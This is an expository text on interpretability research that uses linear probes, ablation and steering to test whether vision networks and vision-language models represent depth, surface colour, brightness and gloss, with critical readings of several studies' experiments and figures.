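Harding includes the error condition because representation is supposed to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither explains anything alone, so the capacity for error shouldn't be a criterion for diagnosing representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also omits the condition because it is redundant for that paper's purposes. The condition still suggests a useful experiment, which is to see how the network behaves on pictures where the probe is wrong. Suppose the probe reads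 4 metres for a car that is 6 metres away. If the network brakes as it would for a car at 4 metres, the reading is probably the estimate it acts on. If it brakes as it would for a car at 6 metres, it must be getting the distance from somewhere else. The same comparison would work where a change of lighting leads a network to misjudge gloss.

Andrew Richmond doubts that anyone needs such a list, because he thinks researchers can understand explanations in terms of representation without first defining what a neural representation is. On that view, the experiments matter more than whether a quantity is called represented. The three conditions are still useful for sorting the experiments, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

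### Two properties that never come apart

A camera 1.5 metres above a flat floor points at the horizon and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In its pictures, the base of a box standing on the floor at distance D appears 1,500/D pixels below the horizon, which is 300 pixels at 5 metres and 150 at 10. If every picture in a data set comes from this camera and every object stands on the floor, an object's inverse distance (1/D) is proportional to how far its base appears below the horizon.

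If one quantity is a fixed positive multiple of another across the dataset, a probe can't show which of them the network encodes. The ridge formula is linear in the labels, so multiplying every label by a constant multiplies the weights by the same constant and leaves R² unchanged. More data of the same kind or a nonlinear probe won't help. Intervening on the activations won't help either if the researcher judges the outcome on the same kind of picture, because any edit that raises one reading raises the other.

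A picture that separates distance from height in the frame does help. A balloon floating 0.75 metres above the floor at a distance of 5 metres has its lower edge 150 pixels below the horizon, where a box at 10 metres would touch the floor. A feature that follows distance should have the value for 5 metres, while one that follows height in the frame should have the value for 10 metres.

Suppose the feature gives a balloon the value for 10. That reading is wrong if the feature represents distance, but correct if it represents height in the frame. Someone who favors the distance interpretation can explain the error by saying that the network never saw a balloon in training and applied a good rule outside its range. If nothing in training separated the two properties, there may be no further fact about which one the feature represents. It is then safer to report what the feature varies with,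 and on which pictures.

### Amount or confidence

A unit responds at its maximum, 1, to a bright lamp in plain view. It responds at 0.5 to both a dimmer lamp and a bright lamp half hidden by a pole. Its value might be an estimate of the lamp's brightness, a measure of the visible light, or the network's confidence that a lamp is on.

A brightness estimate should take the pole into account. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by giving the average of all the brightnesses that fit the evidence. Hiding part of the lamp removes evidence and pulls the estimate towards the average brightness of lamps. If that average is 0.25 and the pole pulls the estimate two thirds of the way there, a lamp of brightness 1 is estimated at 0.5.

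To separate the three, an experiment should vary brightness and occlusion independently and include very dim lamps. It should take place in a dark room, where even a dim lamp is clearly on.

| Lamp | Brightness estimate | Visible light | Confidence that it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1, in full view | 1 | 1 | high |
| Brightness 1, half hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | lower |
| Brightness 0.1, in full view | 0.1 | 0.1 | high |
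| Brightness 0.1, half hidden | 0.2 | 0.05 | lower |

A dim lamp in full view separates confidence from estimated brightness and visible light, because confidence should be high while the other two are low. Half hiding the lamp separates the estimate from visible light, because the estimate rises towards the average while the light falls by half. Other ways of removing evidence, such as fog or blur, should give the same pattern.

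A researcher can also test how later layers use the unit by setting it to 0.5 while the network processes an image of a bright, unobstructed lamp. If the unit encodes brightness, the output should describe a dimmer lamp with the same certainty. If it encodes confidence, the output should become less certain that a lamp is on, and other cues, such as a glow on the wall behind it, should affect the output more.

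### Removing a quantity and writing in a new value

If later layers use a quantity, removing it from the activations should change the output. The simplest way to remove it is to project the activations onto the space perpendicular to the probe's weights:

a′ = (I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²) a

The probe now gives the same answer for every picture, but a freshly fitted probe may still find the quantity in what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) therefore keeps fitting new probes and projecting out their weights until no linear probe does better than guessing. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) runs the rest of the network on the stripped activations and measures how much its performance drops. It compares this drop with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions, since deleting almost anything from a layer can hurt performance.

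The vase example shows how this can mislead. There, a₁ = s + n and a₂ = n, where gloss s has a variance of 4 and lamp strength n has a variance of 9. Projecting out the gloss probe's weights, (1, −1), leaves both units equal to s/2 + n, from which a new probe still predicts gloss with an R² of 0.1. A second round removes the direction (1, 1), leaving nothing. If the network's task was to judge the lamp, its performance collapses, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using gloss. Projecting out the activation pattern, (1, 0), works better because it leaves (0, n), from which no linear probe can predict gloss, and keeps lamp strength intact.

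Removing the quantity can also have no effect even when the network uses it. Other tokens may hold a copy, or a later layer may recompute it from what is left. The next MLP may also recover it in a nonlinear way that linear probes can't detect.

Steering changes the quantity instead of deleting it. To move the probe's reading from its present value c(a) to a chosen value c*, one adds

a′ = a + (c* − c(a)) p

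where p is the activation pattern, scaled as before so that w · p = 1. For the vase, a step along p leaves the lamp unit alone, whereas a step along the weights would lower it. Many studies simply add a fixed multiple of one direction to every input, including some that try to redirect motion in video models.

A successful edit shows that later layers respond to a push along this direction. They may still not rely on it for ordinary pictures, since a large push can produce activations that no picture would. An edit close to the output may only promote a particular word or colour. A failed edit might mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer, the wrong vector or too small a push. The most convincing result is a graded change, in which moving the reading from 5 to 6 metres shifts the output by about a metre without changing the rest of the picture, and an equally large push in a random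 direction does not have the same effect.

### Editing depth in an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) made an early edit of this kind in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text prompts and was trained without explicit depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and discarded any that were offensive or corrupted, or that lacked depth or an identifiable main object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 for fitting and 371 for testing. Generated scenes have no true distances, so they took the labels from MiDaS, a separate network that estimates relative depth from a single picture.

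The probe applied one weighted sum at every location of a self-attention layer to produce a coarse depth map, which was then enlarged to the size of the picture. After the last step, the root mean squared error averaged 0.47 for layers in the second half of the network. The best result from a copy with random weights was 0.95. The network that compresses pictures for Stable Diffusion gave 0.84, so most of the readable depth was not already present in the compressed picture.

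Depth was also readable early. By the fifth step the error had fallen to 0.53, although the decoded picture still looked mostly like noise. In one example, a hotel room, MiDaS could not estimate depth from the partly denoised picture until step 11.

Chen and colleagues shifted each test picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, using five different shifts per picture. During the first three denoising steps, they adjusted the activations of all the self-attention layers until the frozen probes output the shifted map. The model then finished the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. Over 1,855 edits, the depth of the new pictures differed from the shifted maps by a median of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited pictures. They ran a similar test with a probe that separates the main object from its background. The median overlap between the requested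 and actual outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.69.

This is good evidence that the edited activations affect the picture's layout, because producing a specified layout is harder than merely disturbing the picture. But the paper reports no edits of equal size in random directions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement any equally large edit would have produced.

It is less certain that the edited quantity is distance, because a depth map also contains the outlines and positions of objects. A model that used only those would respond to a shifted map in much the same way. A smaller experiment comes closer to testing distance itself. The researchers copied an object's depth into another part of the map and made the copy progressively more distant. A second object appeared in the picture, and in some examples it became blurrier or smaller as its assigned distance grew.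 But they prepared these maps by hand for a few pictures, and they also shrank the copy to respect perspective, so its smaller size was already part of the edit. MiDaS was used both to produce the labels and to evaluate the results, so the findings are about depth as MiDaS estimates it.

The error condition is hard to apply here because no finished scene exists at the third denoising step for the reading to be wrong about. The reading is more like a plan, which the finished picture may or may not match.

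### Readable in the encoder, missing from the answer

A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model so that people can ask questions about pictures. Researchers can therefore compare a probe's readings from inside the model with the model's answers.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with scatter plots in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. Their 768 plots had between 1 and 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour, at whole-number coordinates. The models were asked to list the coordinates of all the points. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision's peaked at 60 per cent and also fell to 20, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

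Yet linear probes on the encoders of all three models recovered the positions with 100 per cent accuracy, including combinations of coordinates absent from training. Probes on the language layers did worse, especially in LLaVA-OneVision. When the researchers put the correct coordinates into the prompt, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the basic questions. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is the handoff from the encoder to the language model.

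The perfect encoder score is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. For LLaMA-3.2, the probe received all 1,601 patch vectors joined end to end, about two million numbers. Each patch has a fixed place in that input, so the probe can locate a red square just by detecting which patch contains it. A probe on raw pixels might do well for the same reason, but the study did not test one. The language probes received only the tokens of the written prompt, so some of the drop in score may come from the different inputs.

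The researchers also tested the encoders causally, by replacing the tokens that cover a data point with those from another plot. In the earliest layer, this always changed the answer to match, because swapping tokens there amounts to swapping that part of the image. In deeper layers, swapping only these tokens worked less well than swapping the whole layer, so the relevant information had spread to other tokens. The swaps show that the models use the encoder's activations, but not that they use the weighted sum the probe found.

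Training can improve the handoff. After training on 100,000 examples that included such questions, LLaMA-3.2 correctly named the position of a given point 91.7 per cent of the time, up from 63.9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent without special training.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that differ in only one respect, such as which way a bicycle is heading. This removes many correlated properties that a probe could otherwise rely on. They tested six small models with objects at distances of 5 to 50 metres. For each binary question and distance, they fitted probes on 800 pictures and tested them on 100 from a simulated town that was not used for fitting.

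With a bicycle 5 metres away, Ovis2.5 gave the correct direction in 49 per cent of its answers, which is no better than guessing. A probe on the last layer of its encoder reached 86.2 per cent. A probe on the last activation before the model chooses a word reached 84.0 per cent, so here the information was still present after the encoder, but the answers didn't reflect it. All six models showed this gap, with 38 to 50 per cent of their answers correct and probes on the final activation reaching 75 to 87 per cent.

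InternVL3.5 had an even larger gap when asked which of a truck's blinkers was on. Its answers were at chance (50 per cent), but the probe on its last activation scored 99.9 per cent. The probe on its encoder scored only 53.9 per cent, but its input was an average over all patches, which discards most of the information about left and right. The failure therefore occurs between the final activation and the output word. Theodoridis and colleagues call such cases cognitive failures, as opposed to perceptual failures, in which no linear probe can find the information at the last layer.

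Some gaps may arise because the model splits its probability among several near-synonyms, so that no correct answer ranks first. This explained some of the gaps in counting and object detection, but not the one for the blinkers. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 800 labelled pictures of the same kind, while the model answered without any.

The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions while asking for a description of the picture. InternVL3.5 had named the correct blinker in 31 pictures, and steering switched its description to the other blinker in 26 of them. The researchers counted steering as successful if any of five strengths worked. For blinkers, they also steered the token from which the model predicts its next word, so steering may simply have made the word "left" or "right" more likely. Steering did not have the expected effect for the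 bicycle's direction. Steering along the blinker probe's direction can thus change what InternVL3.5 writes in a description, even though the model answers a direct question about the blinkers with only chance accuracy.

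## Brightness, surface colour and gloss

The grey card in the sun and the white card in the shade illustrate an old problem in vision science, which has a separate word for each quantity involved. Illumination is the light falling on a card, reflectance is the share of that light the card sends back, and luminance is the light that arrives from the card, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. Lightness and brightness describe appearance. Lightness is how pale or dark a surface looks, which is a person's impression of its reflectance. Brightness is how much light seems to come from the surface, which is an impression of its luminance. A white wall at dusk, for example, has high lightness but low brightness.

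Papers on neural networks use these words more loosely. "Brightness" often means the average pixel value, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. Pixel values also differ from luminances. Under sRGB, the standard coding for images on screens, a pixel at half the maximum value represents about 21 per cent of the maximum luminance.

### Why reflectance needs an estimate of the light

For a matte surface,

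L = R × E

where L is luminance, R is reflectance and E is illumination, in units that give a perfectly reflecting surface a luminance equal to E. A reflectance of 0.8 under 50 units of light gives a luminance of 40, and so does a reflectance of 0.4 under 100 units. If the light can be anywhere between 40 and 1,000 units, a luminance of 40 fits every reflectance from 1 down to 0.04.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

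log L = log R + log E

In base-10 logarithms, log R + log E is −0.10 + 1.70 = 1.60 for the first surface and −0.40 + 2.00 = 1.60 for the second. The logarithm of the reflectance is the difference log R = log L − log E, so reading it requires an estimate of the illumination. If one unit in a layer carried log L for a patch and another carried log E, a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 would read log R, just as the probe in the vase example subtracted the lamp. An error in the estimate of log E produces an equal and opposite error in log R. If a network estimates the light on the first surface at 62.5 units instead of 50, its estimate of the surface's reflectance will be 0.64 instead of 0.8.

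When two neighbouring patches lie under the same light, subtracting one log luminance from the other cancels the illumination and leaves the log ratio of their reflectances. But the edge of a shadow also produces a luminance ratio, and ratios don't determine the absolute reflectances, so estimating those requires a further assumption. Suppose three patches under the same light have luminances of 40, 20 and 10. Assuming that the brightest patch is white gives an illumination of 40 and reflectances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Assuming instead that the average reflectance is 0.35 gives an illumination of about 67 and reflectances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. For colour, roughly the same equation holds separately for long, medium and short wavelengths, so there are three illuminations to estimate.

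### Contrast in image encoders and in people

A pattern's contrast stays the same when the illumination changes. Stripes whose luminance varies between 30 and 50 have a contrast of (50 − 30)/(50 + 30) = 0.25. Under twice the light, their luminance varies between 60 and 100, and the contrast is still 0.25. A network that has to recognise objects in any light would therefore benefit from responding to contrast and largely ignoring the luminance level.

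Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, compared the image encoders of 45 models with measurements of human vision. They gave an encoder two images, such as a faint striped patch on a grey field and the plain grey field, and measured the angle between the two activation vectors:

S = (1/π) arccos(F₁ · F₂ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖))

S is 0 if the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Earlier studies had trained a classifier to compare contrasts. Cai and colleagues avoided this because such training introduces its own bias. They also used fractional pixel values as input, since the steps between the 256 levels of an ordinary image file are often larger than the faintest contrast a person can see.

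People are most sensitive to stripes of about two to four cycles per degree of visual angle, and less sensitive to broader or finer ones. None of the encoders reproduced this sensitivity curve. DINOv2 had the most similar curve, peaking at medium widths, while OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded erratically. Many encoders had low sensitivity to very broad stripes. Cai and colleagues suggest that training may have made them partly insensitive to illumination, which tends to change gradually across a scene. As patterns got dimmer, all the encoders also lost sensitivity faster than people do, perhaps because their training photographs were mostly well exposed.

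The match was much better for contrast masking, the effect by which a strong pattern makes a faint one on top of it harder to see. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the slopes of the human data, possibly because photographs contain many overlapping patterns but seldom a barely visible pattern on a blank background. The same two models also came closest to contrast constancy, the effect by which clearly visible stripes of equal contrast look equally strong whatever their width. Larger models didn't agree better with people than smaller ones.

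A linear probe could reliably detect a faint pattern that hardly changes the angle between whole activation vectors, if the pattern always shifts the activation in the same direction. The poor detection results therefore show only that faint contrasts make up a small part of what the encoder computes. The contrasts may still be present in the activations.

### Lightness illusions

In Adelson's checker-shadow picture, a pale square in the shadow of a cylinder has the same luminance as a dark square in full light, just as a surface with reflectance 0.8 under 50 units of light matches one with reflectance 0.4 under 100. People see the shadowed square as much lighter, which is correct for the surface colours of the board but wrong for the luminance of the pixels. A simpler effect, lightness contrast, makes a grey patch look darker on a white background than on a black one.

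*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects in a toolbox of 30 findings from psychology for testing networks. A decoder is trained on pictures of grey shapes to predict the lightness at the spot where a small white arrow points. The researcher then points the arrow at each of the two squares. Equal predictions suggest that the decoder reads luminance, while a higher prediction for the shadowed square would resemble human perception.

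A higher answer would be more informative than equal answers. In pictures of plain grey shapes, lightness and pixel value go together, so the decoder could learn to report either, and pixel value is probably easier to find. The network could have a good estimate of reflectance along another direction that the decoder would miss. A fairer search would fit the decoder to true reflectance in rendered scenes with shadows, then check whether it makes the same mistakes as people. Biscione and colleagues note that some earlier studies of illusions in networks report similarities to human vision, while others report mixed or contrary results.

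### Networks that learn surface colour

Colour constancy is the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, trained networks on it directly. They rendered objects floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. Each object had the surface of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples ordered by hue, lightness and colourfulness. Rendering each chip under 279 natural lights produced 446,400 images. They trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers to identify the chip in each image.

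For testing, they used four new lights and 330 of the chips. The median accuracy across chips and lights was 80 per cent. Copies of the network that had trained under a single light had a median of zero. A second score, the colour constancy index, compares the error with the change in the light:

index = 1 − error / shift

The shift is how far the new light moves the chip's colour in a space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different. The error is how far the chosen chip lies from the correct one in that space. If the light moves a colour by 10 units and the network picks a chip 2 units away from the correct one, the index is 0.8. The index is about 0 if the network ignores the light, and below 0 if its error is larger than the shift. The index exceeded 0.83 in three quarters of the test images, which is near the top of the range for people.

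Linear probes on each of the five layers showed that the index rose steadily with depth. Without the coloured patches on the wall, it rose just as fast up to the second layer but more slowly from the third, so the later layers evidently used the patches. When Flachot and colleagues lit the object and the room differently, the network's median accuracy fell to zero, and its errors grew with the difference between the two lights (correlation 0.59). A network should fail in this way if it estimates surface colour by subtracting the light of the room.

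Flachot and colleagues also compared the network with a correction that divides each colour channel by the true value of the room's light. The correction had a median error of 2.9 units and the network's was 0, which they take as a sign that the network found a better method. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it chose among fixed chips about 7.5 units apart and a small error could round to the correct chip. The correction produced a continuous colour, so its small errors were not rounded away. All the training lights also had the same peak intensity, so the networks had to estimate the light's colour much more than its strength. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the networks can tell a surface with reflectance 0.8 under a light of intensity 50 from one with reflectance 0.4 under a light of intensity 100.

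Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, tested a network that predicts a surface colour for every pixel, using a task that people had already done in virtual reality. The participants memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. Under a new light, they picked which of five differently coloured lizards looked the same as the one they had memorised. One of the five had the true surface colour. Another sent the eye the same light as the original had, so someone with no colour constancy would pick that one.

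The researchers then disabled the usual cues one by one. They placed the lizards on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same under every light, or added a bright object that always looked neutral. They also added objects with colours opposed to the light, or recoloured the existing surfaces, to mislead an estimate based on the scene's average colour. The table gives the change in the constancy index, averaged over an indoor and an outdoor scene, on a scale where 100 is full constancy. The last column is for a classical algorithm that assumes the average surface is grey.

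| Cue disabled | People | Network | Grey-world algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate surroundings | −19 | −17 | −5 |
| Brightest patch | −5 | −6 | −1 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −18 | −51 | −52 |
| Scene average, by recolouring surfaces | −74 | −83 | −50 |

The network scored 0.76 on a measure where 1 is the level of agreement among people, while the best classical algorithms scored about 0.57. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues had already retrained the second half of the network on images of the same two scenes with all cues intact, so its good performance in that condition is unsurprising and the altered scenes are the real test. The network reacted far too strongly to added objects. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues attribute part of this to their scoring, which becomes unstable when the network predicts nearly the same colour for all five lizards.

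### Colour that is no longer in the picture

A probe for colour can also pick up an object's typical colour. In ordinary photographs of bananas, the colour in the picture and the typical colour are both yellow. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, separated the two by converting photographs to greyscale. The photographs showed 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical, or canonical, colours. They also evened out the distribution of grey levels so that the probes could not identify yellow objects by their paleness. They trained linear probes on averaged patch tokens from five encoders and tested them on kinds of object absent from the probes' training data.

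The best layer of each encoder gave an accuracy of about 76 to 82 per cent with colour photographs and 40 to 44 per cent with grey ones, a drop of 33 to 40 points. Most of the readable colour information therefore came from visible colour, but accuracy on the grey photographs was still well above the 14 per cent that always answering "white", the most common label, would score. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on the grey photographs, with accuracy rising from 41.8 per cent for the smallest to 48.0 per cent for the largest.

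To find out what remained, Chen and colleagues took images of familiar objects that had been recoloured, such as a blue strawberry, and converted these to grey as well. Probes for the altered colour did hardly better than guessing, while probes for the canonical colour did about as well as on the original pictures. The remaining signal thus follows the kind of object. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the colour probe's prediction also matched the canonical colour of the object predicted by a second probe in roughly 55 to 65 per cent of cases. In some encoders, though, colour became readable before object identity was most readable, so coarser cues such as texture may contribute.

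Vision-language models show the same confusion when they answer questions. Chen and colleagues showed three of them grey photographs and asked for the colour of the object. The models gave the correct answer, grey, for only 15 to 23 per cent of the objects. A probe for "yellow" can therefore respond to a banana in a black-and-white photograph, and a researcher who has tested it only on ordinary colour photographs would not know.

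### Gloss without labels

A glossy surface reflects some light as a mirror would. The strength of this mirror-like reflection, called specular reflectance, is a scene property. The highlights it produces also depend on the surface's shape, the lighting and the viewpoint. People can only partly separate these influences. For example, a bumpy surface tends to look glossier than a flatter one of the same material.

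In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) asked whether a network would learn to see gloss in the same way without any labels. They rendered 10,000 images of a bumpy sheet, half with high specular reflectance and half with low, under six natural lighting environments and with varying colour and depth of relief. Ten PixelVAE networks, each with different starting weights, learned to compress an image into ten numbers and to predict each pixel from those numbers and the preceding pixels. For comparison, ten supervised networks, each with a layer of ten units just before the output, learned to classify the same images as high or low gloss.

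A linear classifier separated glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3 per cent accuracy using the unsupervised codes and 99.4 per cent using the ten units of the supervised networks. No single number in the unsupervised code separated them nearly as well as all ten together. The code also held more information about lighting and relief than the supervised layer did.

The classifier is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its value before the final yes or no is a scalar feature that measures how far an image is from the boundary between matte and glossy. Storrs and colleagues compared this value with 20 people's ratings of 50 new images whose specular reflectance varied continuously. The average R² was 0.84 for the unsupervised networks and 0.40 for the supervised ones. True specular reflectance predicted the ratings with an R² of 0.73. The unsupervised readout therefore predicted people's ratings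 better than true reflectance did, which is only possible if it shares some of their errors.

Storrs and colleagues looked for those errors in sequences of seven images in which only the depth of the relief changed. A perfect estimate of reflectance would stay constant across each sequence. People usually saw deeper relief as glossier, but in 7 of the 20 sequences perceived gloss peaked at an intermediate depth. The unsupervised networks predicted which of these patterns would occur in 18 sequences, with a median R² of 0.71. The supervised networks had a median R² of −1.45, because in most sequences they predicted roughly the opposite of what people saw. Storrs and colleagues had picked sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed, which makes the test sharper but the gap larger than it would be on a random sample.

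The supervised networks had learned only two categories, whereas people were judging degrees of gloss, so Storrs and colleagues trained another version on continuous reflectance values. It estimated the true values almost perfectly and predicted human judgements better than the two-category version did, but still less well than the unsupervised networks did.

They also moved the codes along the direction that separates matte from glossy and used the networks to generate new images from them. Twenty people ranked the images by gloss, and their rankings closely followed how far the codes had been moved. The direction can therefore be used to control gloss in generated images as well as to read it from the codes. Reducing the contrast, sharpness or area of the highlights in an input image lowered the gloss value, which suggests that the value depends largely on these three cues.

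### One filter against a deep network

*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) used a much more varied set of 3,888 images, combining 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints. People moved a slider until a reference object looked as glossy as the one in the image. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 295 remained, and at least three of them judged each image.

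The average judgements correlated only 0.52 with true specular reflectance. The median correlation between one person and the average of the others was 0.86, so most of the error was systematic. Storrs and colleagues had found a much closer relation between appearance and reflectance (an R² of 0.73, or a correlation of about 0.85), but their images showed one kind of surface under six lightings. Morimoto and colleagues found that small selections from their own images could also give high correlations by chance, so how well people appear to judge reflectance depends heavily on the images used.

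They then trained networks of different sizes on either the human judgements or the true reflectances. The smallest had a single filter, a grid of weights covering 15 by 15 pixels in three colours. This network slides the filter over the image, computes a weighted sum at each position, keeps the largest value and adds a constant. Its output correlated 0.65 with human judgements of images it had not trained on. A network with three layers of 64 filters predicted human judgements about as well as one person's judgements predict another's.

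Estimating true reflectance took a much larger model, the 18-layer network ResNet-18, and about 380,000 additional training images. The network's estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the truth, but their correlation with human judgements stayed below 0.5. This is roughly what one would expect if the network's errors were unrelated to people's, because the correlation between the two would then be the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.9 × 0.52, or about 0.47. Even a perfect estimate of reflectance would correlate only 0.52 with human judgements on these images. The single filter's correlation of 0.65 exceeds this, so the filter must share some of people's errors.

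To tell whether a gloss probe tracks reflectance or appearance, researchers can examine its errors on images where the two differ, such as images of the same material with deeper bumps or under flatter lighting. The labels used in fitting aren't enough to tell, because Storrs and colleagues fitted their probe to true high and low reflectance and its values still followed appearance. High accuracy on a two-way split isn't enough either, since both kinds of network separated glossy from matte surfaces almost perfectly. A researcher without human ratings can still check whether the probe's output stays constant when only the relief or the lighting changes.

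The single filter also shows that a human-like gloss readout may need little computation. The filter is mainly a bright blob with one or two diagonal ridges, a shape that responds to highlights. Morimoto and colleagues don't claim that the brain contains such a filter. But if a deep layer of some encoder predicts gloss ratings with a correlation of 0.65, the encoder may only be detecting highlights. Comparing it with a linear readout from raw pixels wouldn't reveal this, because that baseline is too weak. In a separate test, with correlations averaged over 24 three-layer networks, the pixel readout reached only 0.13, while readouts from the first, second and third layers reached 0.64, 0.67 and 0.79, so most of the improvement came with the first layer of filters.

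The filter generalised well to new images. Its output correlated at about 0.63 with ratings of 42,120 images from another laboratory, and it sorted 185 photographs of real materials into matte and glossy with 91.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.9 per cent for the three-layer network. Its colours came from the training images. It had a yellowish centre and bluish surroundings, like sunlit highlights against skylight, and when the researchers rotated the colours of the lighting by 90 degrees and retrained it, the filter's colours rotated too.

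Neither study's readout always matches how glossy a surface looks to people. People see a bright spot as a highlight only if it fits the shape of the surface around it. When Storrs and colleagues shifted the highlights sideways so that they no longer fitted, their networks' gloss values did not measurably change, perhaps because the networks had learned little about three-dimensional shape from still images of one kind of surface. Morimoto and colleagues' networks gave lower values on average when highlights were out of place, as people do, but rotating the highlights raised the value for about a fifth of the images.

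## Depth and viewing direction

Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface that a pixel shows. A single image does not determine it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 100 pixels tall at a distance of 15 metres, and so does a toy car 15 centimetres tall at 1.5 metres. A whole scene could also be ten times larger and ten times farther away and produce the same image. Any estimate of depth from one image therefore depends on assumptions about what scenes usually look like.

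### Cues to depth

*DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) describes six cues that people use to judge depth. Objects on the ground appear higher in the picture, closer to the horizon, when they are farther away. Familiar objects look smaller at a distance, and surface textures look denser. For example, from a camera 1.5 metres above a floor with half-metre tiles, a tile that begins 5 metres away is about 100 pixels wide and 27 tall, while one that begins 10 metres away is about 50 wide and 7 tall. Parallel lines such as kerbs converge with distance. An object that hides part of another is nearer, and a shadow can show whether an object touches the floor.

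Among depth cues, occlusion shows only which of two objects is nearer. Texture and converging lines give relative distances along a surface. An object of a familiar kind, such as a car, gives a distance in metres if it is the usual size, and an object's height in the picture does too if the camera's height is known. A network may therefore order objects correctly by depth without estimating their distances in metres.

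The 2024 protocols mostly tested judgements of this simpler kind. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues averaged the activations over each of two regions of a photograph and fitted a linear classifier to the difference. For depth, the classifier had to tell which region was farther away. Apart from a constant, it checks which region's average v has the larger w · v, so the probe tests for a scalar feature that ranks regions by depth. Other tasks were to tell whether two regions lay on the same plane or were made of the same material, whether one object supported another, and whether a shadow belonged to an object. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 did well on depth, planes, support and shadows, and less well on material and on matching the parts of a partly hidden object.

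Danier and colleagues built a task for each of the six cues, such as finding the horizon or the point where parallel lines meet, and tested 20 models. They used nonlinear probes because they saw no reason to expect the answers to be a linear function of the activations, and because these probes did better in practice. Depth Anything V2, which was trained to estimate depth, came first overall and CLIP came last. Models that did well on the cues also tended to do well when a linear probe predicted depth, but performance on the cues had little relation to accuracy in classifying images.

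That is weak evidence that the models compute depth from the cues. When Danier and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks, the accuracy of a linear depth probe on indoor photographs fell from 87.8 to 87.1 per cent. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent only when the probe also received the original activations.

### Depth from position alone

A probe can use the position vectors in a vision transformer to predict depth fairly well without using the picture's content. ViT-Base has 196 position vectors with 768 entries each. If they are linearly independent, as random ones almost always are, then for any choice of one number per position, some set of weights produces those numbers. A linear probe could use such weights to return roughly the data set's average depth map for every picture, which is a good guess for photographs of rooms.

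Danier and colleagues guarded against this in their texture task by flipping pictures at random, so that the higher of two regions was not always the farther one. They also ran a baseline that replaced the activations with each pixel's coordinates.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, instead used a random-weight network as the baseline. Sanghavi probed a ViT-Base trained only to classify images. The probes were fitted on 675 pictures from NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor photographs with measured depths, to predict the average depth of each patch. The table gives the mean absolute error on 654 test pictures, in units of 10 metres. Layer 0 is the patch vectors before any attention.

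| Layer | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 4 | 0.0887 | 0.1112 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

The trained network's lowest error is 0.0875, or about 88 centimetres, at layer 8. Sanghavi reports a 23 per cent improvement over the best random-weight error of about 0.107, but a fall from 0.107 to 0.0875 is only about 18 per cent. Compared with layer 8 of the random network, the improvement is 22 per cent. In either comparison, training reduces the error by 20 to 25 centimetres. Sanghavi plausibly attributes the random network's success mostly to position, but a probe on coordinates alone would have tested this directly.

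The study also probed for boundaries, meaning whether a patch overlaps a human-drawn outline. Those probes did best at layer 5, and Sanghavi concludes that depth emerges two to three layers later. Comparing the best layers doesn't support this, because depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8. The early layers are better evidence that depth emerges after boundaries. By layer 3, the boundary probes had made 96 per cent of their total improvement and the depth probes only 20 per cent. The largest drop in depth error came between layers 3 and 4.

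### Removing the depth direction

Sanghavi then projected the probe's weights w out of the activations and ran the same probe again. The error rose from 0.0875 to 0.1601 at layer 8, and by 49 to 165 per cent across all layers. Removing a random direction usually changed the error by less than 1 per cent, but by about 9 per cent at layer 0. Sanghavi takes this as evidence that nearly all the depth signal lies in a single direction.

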